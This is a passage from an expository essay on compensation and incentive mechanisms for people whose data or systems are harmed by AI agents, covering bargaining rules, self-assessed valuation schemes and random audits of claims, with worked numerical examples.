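Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, replied that the failure depends on who holds the right at the start. If residents can forbid all pollution, they overstate the harm to get more compensation. If the firm can pollute as much as it likes, residents have to pay it to stop, and they understate the harm so that their neighbours pay instead. Neeman's solution is to divide the right, so that the firm may produce up to some fraction of its capacity without asking but needs the residents' agreement to produce more. Residents who might end up either paying or being paid have less reason to skew their reports in one direction.

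In one of Neeman's examples, with fifteen residents, his rule leads to the efficient result if the firm starts with the right to produce at between 53.1% and 53.8% of capacity. Neeman argues that because a range of values works, legislators could set a few standard divisions of rights for broad classes of cases. But this range is less than one percentage point wide, which doesn't leave them much room for error. In the same example, no division works when he changes one parameter, which governs how quickly the benefits of production and clean air level off, from 0.7 to 0.6.

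Where no division of rights works, Neeman would allow compulsory arbitration, which can leave a party worse off than under its starting rights. If the firm's profit is known and the harm is proportional to production, that party is the firm, and the loss the arbitrator has to impose on it shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

This seems to avoid the results of Rob and of Mailath and Postlewaite, but it may leave the harmed parties worse off. Neeman gives the firm an initial right to a share of production roughly equal to the probability that full production will turn out to be worthwhile. In the example with an average loss of 30 and a gain of 40 per user, that probability approaches 1 in a large store. The operator would therefore start with the right to do nearly everything, and the users would have almost no rights for it to infringe. The arbitrator reaches the efficient decision without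 much coercion because the starting rights already favour the operator. That may be a sensible way to govern pollution, but it gives up the promise that the agent will leave nobody worse off.

Neeman also thinks his results explain why liability rules often do better than property rules when one party's activity harms others. A compulsory procedure for settling disputes doesn't need everyone's consent, so no one can hold out.

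### Agreeing before anyone knows the loss

The users of a data store might accept terms when they open their accounts, long before they know how much any particular reorganisation would harm them. Goldlücke and Schmitz (2018), in *Pollution claim settlements reconsidered*, study this order of events with one firm and one town. The town might, for example, be deciding whether to allow fracking while its effects are still uncertain. The firm proposes a contract, and the town accepts or refuses it before privately learning how much harm it would suffer.

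Suppose an operator gains 40 from an action and a single user loses 10, 30 or 50, each with equal probability. If either side can make payments of any size, the operator can charge the user a fixed fee of 13.33 and offer the full 40 for permission to act. The user will permit the action at a loss of 10 or 30 and refuse at 50, which is the efficient decision each time. On average, the user breaks even by signing and the operator keeps the whole net gain.

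The contract leaves the user no worse off on average, but it can leave them worse off in a particular case. A user who learns that the action would cause them a loss of 50 refuses it and still owes the operator 13.33. Many users would be unable or unwilling to pay an operator for not acting, so Goldlücke and Schmitz also consider the case where only the operator can pay the user.

With three or more possible losses, the operator may then do too much harm rather than too little. With these numbers, Goldlücke and Schmitz's model gives a contract that pays the user about 24.50 after a report of 10 or 30. After a report of 50 it pays nothing, yet the action still goes ahead two times in eleven. The user has no reason to lie and still breaks even on average. The operator can't charge the user a fee, so it profits by acting in some cases where the loss exceeds the action's value.

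The remedy is to stop the operator from writing the terms. An adjudicator could require a standing offer of 40, or of any sum between 30 and 40, with no fee. The user would accept if their loss were 10 or 30 and refuse if it were 50, so the decision would be right and the user would never be worse off. This works for a single user, but the problem of large groups returns when many users each hold a veto, and people who have no dealings with the store haven't signed anything.

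### When the parties know each other's losses

Hal Varian's compensation mechanism handles the money differently, by having both the operator and the harmed party state the harm. It suits harm that varies in amount. Suppose an agent sends queries to another company's service, and every million queries costs that company 5.

Before the agent sends anything, the operator and the company each announce a cost per million queries. The operator then decides how many queries its agent will send. It pays at the rate the company announced, plus a small penalty if the two rates differ, and the company receives compensation at the rate the operator announced.

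If the operator announces 7, the company makes a profit of 2 on every million queries and wants more of them, so it announces a low rate, such as 1, to encourage the operator. But an operator that expects this would also announce 1, to avoid the penalty. The company would then lose 4 on every million queries, so it would rather announce a high rate to discourage the traffic. The only announcements that neither side wants to change are 5 from both. The operator then takes the full harm into account, its payments equal the compensation the company receives, and the company is no worse off.

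The mechanism meets all the conditions that Rob, and Mailath and Postlewaite, found incompatible. It can do so because it assumes, as they do not, that both parties know how large the harm is and only the adjudicator doesn't. This assumption might hold for two businesses that have worked together for years, but it doesn't hold for the operator of the data store, which has no idea what C would lose.

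Varian partly addresses this case. An operator that doesn't know the harm has a reason to find out, because a wrong announcement brings a penalty. If the same two parties repeat the procedure many times, they may not need to know each other's figures. Each time, the operator can copy the company's last announced rate, and the company can move its own rate slightly in whichever direction raises its profit. If they adjust slowly enough, both rates settle at the true one. This could work for an agent that sends similar queries every night, but not for a single reorganisation, which gives the parties no time to learn.

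### Deciding first and measuring afterwards

All of these rules assume that users know their own losses by the time they report, but B may not. For example, if B's overnight job reads data from C's index, B's loss depends on how fragile that index is. If only C knows that, B can't report a true loss beforehand.

Claudio Mezzetti's 2004 rule separates the decision from the payment. The users first report what they know, including how fragile the index is, and the adjudicator decides whether the reorganisation should go ahead. If it does, the users report their actual losses once they have seen the damage. Each user's payment is the operator's gain minus the actual losses that the other users report. If everyone is honest, A, B and C again receive 20, 40 and 60.

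The payment gives each of them a reason to be honest beforehand. C, for example, ends up with the reorganisation's actual net gain, provided the others report their losses truthfully afterwards. If the index is so fragile that the reorganisation would do more harm than good, C would rather say so and have it stopped.

The rule gives people no financial reason to report their losses truthfully after the harm. A's payment is 100 minus what B and C report, so A receives the same amount whether A reports a loss of 10, 40 or nothing. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* identifies this as the rule's major weakness, because Mezzetti has to assume that people who are indifferent between reports will tell the truth. This indifference is hard to avoid, because an adjudicator with no other evidence can't let a claimant's report after the harm change that claimant's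 own payment.

How much this matters depends on what claimants care about besides their own payment. The die-rolling experiments suggest that most people will be honest when lying brings them nothing. But the businesses in a shared store may be competitors, with a reason to hurt each other. If A reports a loss of 40 instead of 10, A loses nothing, but B receives 10 instead of 40 and C receives 30 instead of 60. Both are then worse off than if the agent had left the store alone.

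The paper that criticises Mezzetti's rule also proposes a repair that makes telling the truth in the later reports strictly better than any lie. But the repair gives up subgame perfection, the requirement that everyone should still have reason to follow the plan after somebody has departed from it, so it could fail once someone has misreported. Mezzetti's rule also has the budget problem, since the honest payments still total 120.

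### Claimants who act together

A rule that gives no single user a reason to lie may still be vulnerable to two users who collude. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, each user's payment rises as the other users' reports fall. If A and B agree to report losses of 0, each receives 100 − 0 − 50 = 50, whereas A would receive 20 and B would receive 40 if they were honest. C, who is not part of the agreement, receives 100. The adjudicator pays out 200 for a harm of 90, and a search for inflated claims would not detect the collusion because no one has overstated a loss.

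The agreement is also easy to keep, because A gets 50 whether A sticks to the false report of 0 or goes back to the true figure of 10. Members of a price-fixing cartel, by contrast, can usually gain by cheating on each other. Even without a partner, A can collect 20 twice by appearing under two names and reporting a loss of 0 for each.

Under Clarke's version, two users together can veto any action without paying tax, even one that would harm them only slightly. If A and B each report a loss of 100, the reorganisation stops, and neither pays because the other's report would have stopped it anyway.

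The operator can also collude with the users when it reports its own gain. Suppose it claims 200 instead of 100. Its charge stays at 90, the users' total loss, but the payments to A, B and C rise from 120 to 420. If the users give some of this back to the operator, all four profit at the expense of whoever covers the shortfall. Varian's mechanism is open to collusion too. If the operator announces a high rate and the harmed company a low one, the adjudicator pays out more than it collects, and the two can share the difference. The adjudicator can prevent this by raising the penalty for differing announcements until the scheme is unprofitable. Mezzetti's rule is more vulnerable because users report their losses after the reorganisation, when a false report can't affect it. If all three users report 0, each receives 100.

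## Values declared before any harm occurs

Users of the data store could declare once a year what their files and systems are worth, long before an agent plans to touch them. Each user would pay a yearly charge in proportion to this declared value, and if an agent later did damage, the adjudicator would award the declared value without asking the user again. Users who overstated the value would pay a higher charge, while those who understated it would risk being undercompensated. Whether these incentives lead users to declare their true loss depends on how likely the harm is, and on whether the declaration changes that likelihood.

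### From land taxes to injuries

The idea comes from taxation. At a 1962 conference in Santiago, the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a way for Latin American governments to value land and houses without relying on corruptible assessors (Harberger 1965, *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*). Owners would declare their own values, the government would publish them, and an owner would have to sell to any bidder who offered, say, 20% more. An owner who declared a low value would pay less tax but risk losing the property. Lawyers objected to forcing people to sell. Harberger answered that someone willing to sell at the declared price should not mind getting 20% more, but this assumes the declaration is honest.

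Saul Levmore's *Self-Assessed Valuation Systems for Tort and Other Law* (1982) extended the idea beyond taxation to tort law, under which people sue for harm. According to *Taking Compensation Private* (Bell and Parchomovsky, 2007), the core of his scheme is that the value an owner reports for property tax is also the price at which anybody, including the government, can force a sale. The same figure could settle an accident claim, so an owner who declared a car at $8,000 to save tax could not ask for $12,000 after somebody wrecked it.

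The economist Robin Hanson proposed using self-assessment for personal injury in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. People would declare how much they would lose in each of many scenarios, and pay a tax based on those figures and on official estimates of how often such events happen. If somebody then hurt them, the court would decide what happened and who was at fault, but would mostly accept the declared figure for the damage. Hanson wants to compensate people for pain, disability and lost leisure, which he says courts largely ignore.

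### A fixed chance of harm

Suppose an agent destroys C's index in any given year with probability h, whatever C declares. C's loss would be 50. C declares x and pays a charge of t for each unit declared, so C's expected gain for the year is

h(x − 50) − tx

Each extra unit of declared value brings C an average of h in compensation and costs t. C's true loss of 50 doesn't affect how h compares with t. If h is 2% and t is 3%, every extra unit loses C money, so C should declare nothing. If h is 5% and t is still 3%, C should declare as much as the rules allow. With a ceiling of 1,000, C would make an average profit of 17.50 a year and would gain 950 if the agent destroyed the index, so C would have a strong reason not to protect it.

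If t equals h, C loses 50h on average whatever C declares, so C has no financial reason to lie or to be honest.

The law professor Richard Epstein argues in *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* (2014) that a workable scheme must "bite both ways", penalising overvaluation as well as undervaluation. A charge proportional to the declared value doesn't do this when the chance of harm is fixed. It encourages everyone to overvalue or everyone to undervalue, and a small error in setting the charge determines which.

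### Taiwan's landowners

*Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) notes that the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen proposed a version of self-assessment at the start of the twentieth century. Taiwan adopted one in 1954. Urban landowners declared what their land was worth and paid tax on that amount, and the government could legally buy the land at that price.

*Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* (Chang, 2012) used data from this regime, which lasted until 1977, to test whether self-assessment produces accurate compensation when a government takes land. Most owners declared less than the market value, which is no more than the land is worth to its owner. Chang considers this rational, mainly because the probability of a compulsory purchase (h in the formula above) was much lower than the tax rate (t).

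Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964) reports that officials announced assessed land values in July 1964 and gave owners a month to declare their own. About 64% of the declarations were at 80% of the assessed value, and 35% were equal to it. Fewer than 1% were higher, and only 0.14% were below 80%. An owner who declared less than 80% risked a purchase at the declared value or a tax bill based on the full assessment.

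A landowner taxed at 1.5% on land worth 100,000 Taiwan dollars would save 300 a year by declaring a value of 80,000. This is worthwhile unless the chance of having to sell at that price is above 1.5% a year, or about one in 67. Until then, the government had not bought any land at its declared value, because of what Taiwan Review calls technical difficulties.

The third of declarations at the full assessed value don't fit the formula, since those owners could have paid less tax by declaring less. Some may have come from public bodies, which owned most of the land in Taipei and had less reason than private owners to save on tax. But 99% of declarations repeated either the assessors' figure or four fifths of it, so they revealed almost nothing about what the land was worth to its owner. Chang did not end up recommending self-assessment. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, in his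 later book he calls market value the least bad basis for compensation and suggests adding bonuses, especially for people likely to value their homes more highly, such as long-term residents.

A scheme for AI agents could easily repeat Taiwan's experience. If agents destroy one index in a thousand each year, any charge above 0.1% leads users to declare as little as possible. The adjudicator would also have to keep lowering the charge as agents became safer.

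### Asking once the plan is known

Bell and Parchomovsky avoid the problem of rare takings by asking owners to value their land only after the government has announced that it wants it. The government can then buy at the owner's figure or drop the plan. If it drops the plan, the owner pays more property tax from then on. An owner who later sells for less than the stated figure must also pay the government the difference.

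In their example, Epstein owns a property that he values at $300,000. Its market value is $250,000, and its tax assessment is $200,000. If the city doesn't buy it, his taxable value rises to $240,000, because the scheme taxes only part of the difference. At a tax rate of 1%, his yearly bill rises from $2,000 to $2,400. If he sells two years later for $210,000, he owes the city $90,000. The extra $400 a year goes to a charity of his choice, because a city that kept it could announce plans just to collect more tax.

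This extra tax does little to deter exaggeration. Each additional dollar that the owner states costs 0.8 cents a year, or 16 cents over twenty years, but brings the owner a full dollar if the city buys. An owner who never intends to sell therefore gains on average by exaggerating whenever the chance of a purchase is above about 14%, provided the higher figure doesn't deter the city from buying. Bell and Parchomovsky admit that owners will base their figures on guesses about the government's plans rather than on their own valuation. They claim only that these figures will be closer to the owner's real value than the market price that courts now award.

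The scheme also works only if the government can leave out an individual property. Bell and Parchomovsky exclude harms that spread to everyone in an area, because the government can't respond to one owner's high figure by sparing that owner. The overnight reorganisation is this kind of harm, because an agent can't move everybody's files and keep the old locations only for C.

### When the declared price affects the harm

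Posner and Weyl would let anyone buy any registered item at its declared price at any time, so declaring a higher price makes a sale less likely. An agent could use declared values in the same way, by going ahead only when its operator would gain more than the operator would have to pay.

Suppose an agent has one opportunity a year to do something that would destroy C's index. The operator's gain is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100. If C declares x, the agent acts with probability (100 − x)/100, and C's expected gain is

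(100 − x)/100 × (x − 50) − tx

Raising x by one unit earns C one more unit whenever the agent acts. It also loses C a profit of x − 50 in one year out of a hundred, because the agent no longer acts, and it adds t to the charge. These effects cancel out at

x = 75 − 50t

Without a charge, C declares 75. Under the random-offer rule, C's figure determines only whether the action goes ahead, but here it also sets the price, so C adds a margin, as any seller without competitors would. With a charge of t = 0.5, C declares the true loss of 50. The agent then destroys the index in half of all years, so an extra unit of declared value brings in half a unit on average and adds half a unit to the charge.

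The tax rate should equal the probability of a sale at the honest price. Posner and Weyl illustrate this with a 30% tax on something that changes hands in 30% of years. Unlike the scheme with a fixed chance of harm, this one penalizes both overstating and understating. At t = 0.5, C loses an average of 25 a year by declaring 50, and 26 by declaring 40 or 60.

However, the right charge depends on the loss. If A and B face similar agents, each of which threatens only one user, the best declarations are:

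| User | True loss | No charge | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 55 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 65 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 75 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Each user is honest at only one of these rates, and the adjudicator would have to know the user's loss to choose that rate. Posner and Weyl concede in a footnote that no single tax rate can be exactly right when the owner's value is unknown. The declarations still put the users in the correct order at every rate, whereas Taiwan's declarations did not produce a correct order.

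The honest rate is also expensive for C, who pays 25 a year to protect something worth 50 and only breaks even when harm occurs. For C to be no worse off than if the agent didn't exist, the charge can be at most about 8.6%, and at that rate C still declares about 71. So with these numbers, the adjudicator can't get both an honest declaration and voluntary participation from C.

Posner and Weyl don't aim for complete honesty, because a high tax discourages owners from improving what they have. Suppose, for example, that an owner could spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value from $100,000 to $200,000. A 30% tax would take $30,000 of the increase, leaving the owner with less than the improvement cost. At 10%, the improvement is worthwhile, although the owner will now overstate the asset's value. Posner and Weyl accept some overstatement because the first reductions in it bring the most benefit.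 With no charge, C's declaration of 75 blocks every action worth between 50 and 75, at an average cost of about 3.1 a year. A charge of 0.25 lowers the declaration to 62.50, which halves the overstatement but removes three quarters of the cost.

They cite an estimate that 2.5% a year is close to the best compromise for a wide range of assets, but favour about 7% after counting other benefits of the tax, such as useful ways to spend the revenue. These rates might suit factories or radio frequencies, which somebody may want to buy in any given year. An adjudicator who used them for rare accidents would have the same problem as Taiwan's government.

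Laboratory experiments suggest that even imperfect declarations can help people agree. In experiments summarised by the Mercatus Center, a developer had to buy several plots from different owners. When the owners' declared prices also set their property tax, they held out more often than owners who faced no such tax, but the developer still assembled the land over 50% more often. For a data store, this would mean that more worthwhile reorganisations go ahead, but it would not ensure that each user is paid the amount they truly lost.

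### An agent that can read the price list

An agent can often choose whom to harm, whereas a buyer of land has to want that particular plot. If the agent can free up disk space by deleting either of two indexes, it will delete the one with the lower declared value. This is efficient if both declarations are honest, because the less valuable index is the one lost.

But suppose C and another user, D, would each lose 50, and the yearly charge is 10% of the declared value. C can afford to pay 5 a year and declares 50. D can afford only 2 and declares 20. The agent will now delete D's index every time, leaving D 30 short. Across a large population, this would shift harm onto people with little money.

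Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) makes a related criticism of Posner and Weyl. A tax on declared values holds people to what they would pay for a thing, rather than the larger sum they would want for giving it up. The gap is probably largest for people with strong attachments and little cash, such as an elderly owner of a family home.

Posner and Weyl doubt that strong attachments are common, and expect fewer to form once people treat most property as something they hold temporarily. They also argue that the tax would make ownership easier for people with little money, because asset prices would fall to between a quarter and a half of their current level. If some people still couldn't pay the tax, private insurers could cover it in return for a share of the profit from a later sale.

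These answers work better for housing than for harm by AI agents. A lower house price helps someone about to buy one, but C built the index and D's medical records aren't for sale. And if an agent destroys something and pays exactly what it was worth, there is no profit for an insurer to share.

Some readers of Posner and Weyl worried that rich people could torment their enemies by buying their jewellery. The reply is that such items rarely change hands, so the tax on them should be low, and owners could protect them cheaply by declaring a very high value. This works if harm remains rare after the adjudicator has set a low charge. With AI agents, that depends on the operator, who could run a cautious agent until users had made low declarations and then switch to a careless one. Users would need to be able to raise their declarations quickly, and they might already have lost something by the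 time they noticed the change.

Epstein says a good scheme has to constrain whoever forces the transfer as well as the owner, and he thinks it is much harder to constrain both than only one. He suggests this may help explain why no active property market was trying self-assessment, even as an experiment, despite all the academic interest.

An agent is an unusually capable taker because it can compare thousands of declared values and find the ones that people set too low by mistake. Posner and Weyl respond to the general worry about mistakes by noting that people already make difficult financial decisions, such as choosing insurance or planning for retirement, and that small pricing errors have small costs. This is true if buyers arrive at random, but if an agent looks for the largest errors, the people who made them will bear most of the harm.

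The adjudicator could hide the declared values from agents and reveal them only after harm occurs. Agents then couldn't single out users who declare low values. But a user's declaration would also stop affecting the chance of harm, so the formula with a fixed probability would apply again, and users would declare either nothing or as much as possible. As a compromise, the adjudicator could show agents the average declared value for a group of users. This would give an agent some idea of the harm it might do, but any one user's declaration would have almost no influence on whether the agent acts.

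The operator and a user could also agree on a false figure. Posner and Weyl discuss a similar deal over an asset with only one likely buyer. The owner declares a low value to save tax, and the buyer promises to pay more than that if it ever buys. They think such deals are fragile because the buyer will be tempted to take the asset at the declared price. A large operator that deals with the same users every day could probably make this promise credible, because it would have a reputation to protect.

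### What people leave off the list

Under Posner and Weyl's plan, anyone could take an unregistered item for free. This gives owners a good reason to register their property, but the same rule would be harsh on victims of AI agents, because someone who has never heard of an agent can't be expected to declare what it might damage. The adjudicator could assign everyone the same default value, but those who kept it would be paid the same amount whatever they had lost.

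Owners also have difficulty declaring values for things that depend on each other. Posner and Weyl give the example of a three-panel painting whose owner values each panel at $1 million separately but the set at $10 million. Losing one panel would cost the owner about $9 million, so an owner who had to price each panel separately would ask for $27 million in total. A buyer who valued the set at $11 million would not pay that. Posner and Weyl propose letting the owner register the three panels as one item.

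This works for a buyer, who has to take the whole set. But an agent might damage only one of the three panels, and the declared value of the set would not show how much the owner had lost. The data store has the same problem, because a lost file may be harmless on its own but stop an overnight job if another file is missing too.

Hanson's list of scenarios deals with partial damage directly. People would rate a limited number of concrete cases, and a formula would fill in the rest. His tax also requires official estimates of how often each event happens. Such estimates exist for car accidents, but not for a type of agent introduced last month. Even with good estimates, people would have to imagine losses they have never experienced, including ones without a market price.

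Posner and Weyl expect software to suggest values that owners can accept or adjust. Most people would probably accept the suggestion. If the operator or a company it paid supplied the software, the operator's side would again be setting the value of the harm.

### Premiums in place of a tax

A reader of Hanson's post commented, "you invented insurance". The comparison is fair, since a person who insures an item for a chosen amount also pays more if that amount is higher. The charge is then a premium, and an insurer that wants to break even has a reason to set the rate close to the actual chance of harm.

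Most people dislike large losses, so insurance gives them another reason to be honest, which the formulas above leave out. If the premium rate equals the probability of harm, C can remove all risk by declaring 50. Any other figure leaves C with a gamble that has no better return on average.

Aversion to risk makes small errors in the premium less damaging. Suppose C has total wealth of 100, the chance of harm is 10%, and C's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a standard model of risk aversion. C declares 50 at a premium rate of 10%, about 32 at 12%, and about 76 at 8%. Someone who cared only about average returns would declare nothing at 12% and the maximum at 8%. But if A has the same wealth and stands to lose only 10, A also declares nothing at 12%. Aversion to risk helps most when a loss is large compared with what the person owns, and does little for the many small losses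 that agents are likely to cause.

Posner and Weyl mention that mutual insurance arrangements already use mechanisms related to theirs. In a simple mutual scheme, members declare values, anyone harmed receives their declared value, and all members share the cost in proportion to what they declared. If every member faces the same 10% risk, each pays an average of 10% of their declared value. The premium adjusts to the chance of harm without anyone having to estimate it. But if agents target certain members, the others pay too much for their own cover and have a reason to declare less.

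When an operator is responsible for the harm, it should pay into the fund as well, or its agent has no reason to be careful. Suppose users A, B and C honestly declare values of 10, 30 and 50, and each faces a 10% risk of loss a year. They pay annual premiums of 1, 3 and 5. The operator pays the declared value of whatever its agent damages, which averages 9 a year. On average, the fund takes in 18 a year and pays out 9 in compensation, so it can return the other 9 to the users.

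Hanson suggests such a refund, which would move money from people who declare above-average losses to people who declare below-average ones. If each user receives 3, A is 2 a year better off than if the agent didn't exist, B breaks even, and C is 2 a year worse off because C has more to protect. The fund could fully compensate C only by giving larger refunds to people who declare more, which would cancel the charge meant to keep declarations honest.

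## Random audits of claims

Every user pays a charge on declared values every year, even if no agent harms them. An adjudicator can instead wait until harm has occurred, pay most claims without checking them, and audit a few at random. Honest claimants pay nothing for this system, and claimants who lie risk losing more than they could gain by lying. This audit lottery relies on evidence, whereas the argument for flat payments was based on the assumption that there was none.

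### How often to check

Suppose a claimant with a true loss of l reports a larger loss, r. The adjudicator audits claims of that size with probability q, and an audit always reveals the true loss. Without an audit, the claimant receives r. With one, the claimant receives nothing, not even compensation for the real loss, and pays a fine of F. On average the lie brings in

(1 − q)r − qF

An honest report brings in l, audit or no audit. Honesty is therefore at least as good as the lie if

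q ≥ (r − l) / (r + F)

The top of the fraction is the gain from a successful lie, and the bottom is how much worse off the claimant is if caught than if the lie succeeds. If A has lost 10 and considers claiming 50, and the fine is 50, the adjudicator must audit 40% of claims for 50, or 80% if there is no fine.

Larger claims need more frequent audits because a liar gains more from them. With a fine of 50, keeping A honest requires auditing 14% of claims for 20, 25% of claims for 30 and 60% of claims for 100.

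The adjudicator doesn't know l, so it has to deter someone with no loss at all, who has the most to gain from lying. That requires an audit rate of r/(r + F). For the honest claims of A, B and C, the rates are 17%, 37.5% and 50%, or about one audit on average instead of three. At these rates every lie pays zero on average, whatever the liar has really lost. If C, who would get 50 by telling the truth, padded the claim by even 1, C's average payment would fall to zero.

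A fine of 950 would cut the audit rate for claims of 50 to 5%, and a fine of 4,950 would cut it to 1%. With unlimited fines, audits would cost almost nothing. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) connects this idea with Gary Becker's and George Stigler's work on the economics of crime, but its model rules out unlimited fines because people can't pay more than they own and the law limits what an authority may do to them. Actual penalties are often modest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll, the full fee is enough to deter evasion if the state catches one evader in 21.

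A small business with a wrecked index may not be able to pay a fine as large as its claim. The adjudicator could ask claimants to deposit the fine in advance as a bond, but then some people with real losses couldn't afford to claim. If there is no fine, r/(r + F) equals 1, so the adjudicator has to check every claim to deter people who lost nothing.

### Paying more for a verified claim

The theory of audits starts with Townsend's contracts, which in their basic form always audit some reports and never audit the rest. Auditing with certainty is wasteful, because claimants who expect to lose by lying when an audit is certain still expect to lose when it is slightly less than certain, and the adjudicator saves some of the cost.

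Border and Sobel worked out how the odds of an audit should vary with the amount reported. They consider an authority that collects money from people whose wealth it can't see, such as a tax office or bandits demanding tribute from a village. People gain by understating their wealth, so the lowest reports attract the most audits and the highest report attracts none. People claiming compensation gain by overstating their losses, so the largest claims should attract the most audits and a claim for nothing needs none.

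Border and Sobel found that people who pass an audit should generally get some money back, so that honest people hope to be audited. The authority can charge everyone more at first and return the extra to those who pass. Honest people still pay the same on average, but liars never get the rebate.

The adjudicator can pay less than the full amount on unaudited claims and more than the full amount when an audit verifies a claim. Suppose it pays 25 on an unaudited claim of 50 and 100 on a verified one. With a fine of 50, it now needs to audit only a third of these claims instead of half, and C still receives 50 on average. It could even audit just one claim in 51, paying 2,500 if the claim is verified and 1 on each unaudited claim. Border and Sobel limit rewards to exclude such schemes, because at some point nobody would believe the offer.

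Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png reached a similar conclusion for people who dislike risk. They found that under very general conditions the best policy is to audit some reports at random and reward people found to have told the truth. Their analysis covers insurance as well as tax.

The rewards reduce the number of audits needed, but they leave some honest claimants underpaid. In the example with payments of 25 and 100, two thirds of the people who lost 50 end up 25 short. An operator that has promised to leave each person no worse off breaks that promise to them, even though the average payment covers the loss.

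### When the operator can lie too

The adjudicator may also be unsure whether the operator owes anything. The operator often knows more about this than anyone else, for instance from its agent's logs, but it saves money by denying responsibility. *Optimal Civil Justice Design* (Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, 2024) presents a design for audits in disputes where only the victim knows the size of the loss and only the injurer knows whether it is liable.

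The injurer and the victim each report in confidence to a planner, who acts as the adjudicator. An injurer who admits liability pays what the victim claims, and one who denies it pays nothing. The planner investigates some cases at random, with odds that depend on both reports, and an investigation always uncovers the truth. A victim who lied receives nothing and pays a fine. If the injurer falsely denied liability, the injurer pays a fine and the planner compensates the victim, provided the victim was honest.

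In their numerical example, losses range evenly from 0 to 1,200 and 45% of injurers are liable. The fine is 1,800 for a victim and 3,600 for an injurer, and denials cost more to investigate than admissions. The cheapest policy that keeps both sides honest is:

- When the injurer denies liability and the claim is at most 938, investigate about 21% of cases on average, and more often for larger claims.
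- When the injurer admits liability and the claim is above 938, investigate about 37% of cases on average.
- Leave every other case alone.

The planner ends up investigating roughly one case in eight. Fewer investigations are enough because investigating a denial can reveal a lie by either side. Suppose a victim who lost nothing claims 900. The injurer admits liability 45% of the time, and the victim then collects the 900, which adds 405 to the lie's expected payoff. If the injurer denies liability, the planner investigates 41% of the time and fines the victim 1,800, which subtracts about 405. The victim therefore gains nothing on average by lying, even though the planner never investigates claims that the injurer admits.

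The injurer doesn't know what the victim has claimed, so it can only consider the average chance that a denial leads to an investigation, which is one in six. A false denial therefore costs an average of 600 in fines. The average loss is also 600, so a liable injurer saves nothing by denying it. Investigating denials of smaller claims already creates enough risk for injurers, so the planner can ignore denials when the claim is above 938. It deters false claims above that level more cheaply by checking admissions at the rate r/(r + F), which is 40% for a claim of 1,200.

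If fewer than a third of injurers were liable, the planner would need to investigate only denials, because injurers would seldom be willing to pay a false claim.

Landeo and colleagues propose adding this procedure to American lawsuits before settlement talks. The planner would tell each side what the other had reported, and the two would then settle, because a trial would cost them money and reveal nothing new. They also argue that the American rule, under which each side pays for its own evidence, isn't always best. When liability is moderately likely and society cares enough about full compensation, the side in the wrong should pay for all the evidence.

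Under this scheme, the victim must be able to pay a fine of one and a half times the largest possible loss. The planner also has to know how often injurers are liable and how common each size of loss is. As with Hanson's tax, these figures may not exist for a new kind of agent.

### Keeping the promise to audit

If an audit rule works, all claims are honest and the audits find no false ones. So once the claims have arrived, the adjudicator can save money by skipping the audits. Border and Sobel point out that the auditor already knows what an audit will show and may have to pay a rebate afterwards. But if claimants expect the adjudicator to skip audits, they have no reason to be honest.

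Picard's *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (1996) examines a competitive insurance market where some policyholders are honest and others commit fraud whenever it pays. If insurers can't commit in advance to auditing claims, the honest policyholders are worse off, and their losses may be large enough to shut down the market.

Suppose every claim is for 50, an audit costs 8, and fines go to the state. An auditor that considers only its own costs will audit if at least 16% of claims are false, because 16% of 50 is 8. If fraud is rarer, the auditor stops auditing and fraud increases. Fraud therefore settles at around 16%, and somebody has to pay for the false claims that get through.

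Picard proposes that a common agency take over the cost of audits. If the agency paid half the cost in this example, an 8% fraud rate would be enough to make audits worthwhile. An adjudicator with its own audit budget would have a similar advantage over an operator that checks claims against itself. It could also select the claims for audit in a public draw, so claimants could see whether it was keeping its promise.

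### More claims than auditors

One faulty agent could harm hundreds of businesses in a night, faster than the adjudicator can train new auditors. Suppose 100 users of a large data store have each lost 10, 30 or 50, the fine is 50, and the adjudicator can carry out only 20 audits. If everyone claims 50, each user faces a 20% chance of an audit, and a false claim brings in 30 on average. Lying therefore leaves users who lost 30 no worse off and users who lost 10 much better off.

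Das and colleagues proved that no audit policy can rule out everybody claiming the maximum if the number of audits is at or below a threshold, which is 20 in this example. The threshold is the number of claimants multiplied by the gap between the two largest payments, divided by what a liar loses when caught. Below it, each additional false claim makes the others less likely to be caught, because the same auditors have more claims to cover. With more audits than the threshold, the adjudicator can prevent this outcome by adjusting its audits to the mix of claims it receives.

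They also show that a policy can spend too much on preventing lies. In their simulations, the policy that was best for the paying authority audited more often and allowed fewer lies than the policy that maximized everyone's combined payoff. A payment to a liar costs the authority as much as the liar gains, so it leaves the combined payoff unchanged, but money spent on an audit reduces it.

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) also assumes a fixed number of audits, but no fines, so the worst the authority can do to a liar is pay nothing. Its main example is a regulator giving carbon permits to companies that all want as many as possible. Under the paper's best policy, applied to compensation, the authority would set a cutoff and pay that amount, without an audit, to anyone who claimed less. It would audit a random selection of the larger claims.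 Claimants who passed an audit would receive their full loss, and those who were not audited would receive less than they claimed.

In one example with two claimants and one audit, losses can be anything from 0 to 100, and the cutoff is about 16. Someone who lost nothing can therefore get 16 for certain, so a lie must not bring in more than that on average. If a claim pays 32 when unaudited, the authority must audit it half the time; if it pays 64, three times in four.

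This scheme focuses audits on large claims and gives people with modest losses little reason to exaggerate. But it pays 16 to anyone who asks, so the adjudicator must still check who used the data store. And when audits are scarce, most people with large losses would receive less than they lost. Brzustowski and Erlanson acknowledge that this may look unfair, and compare it to the lotteries some research funders use to choose between applicants.

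### Audits that get it wrong

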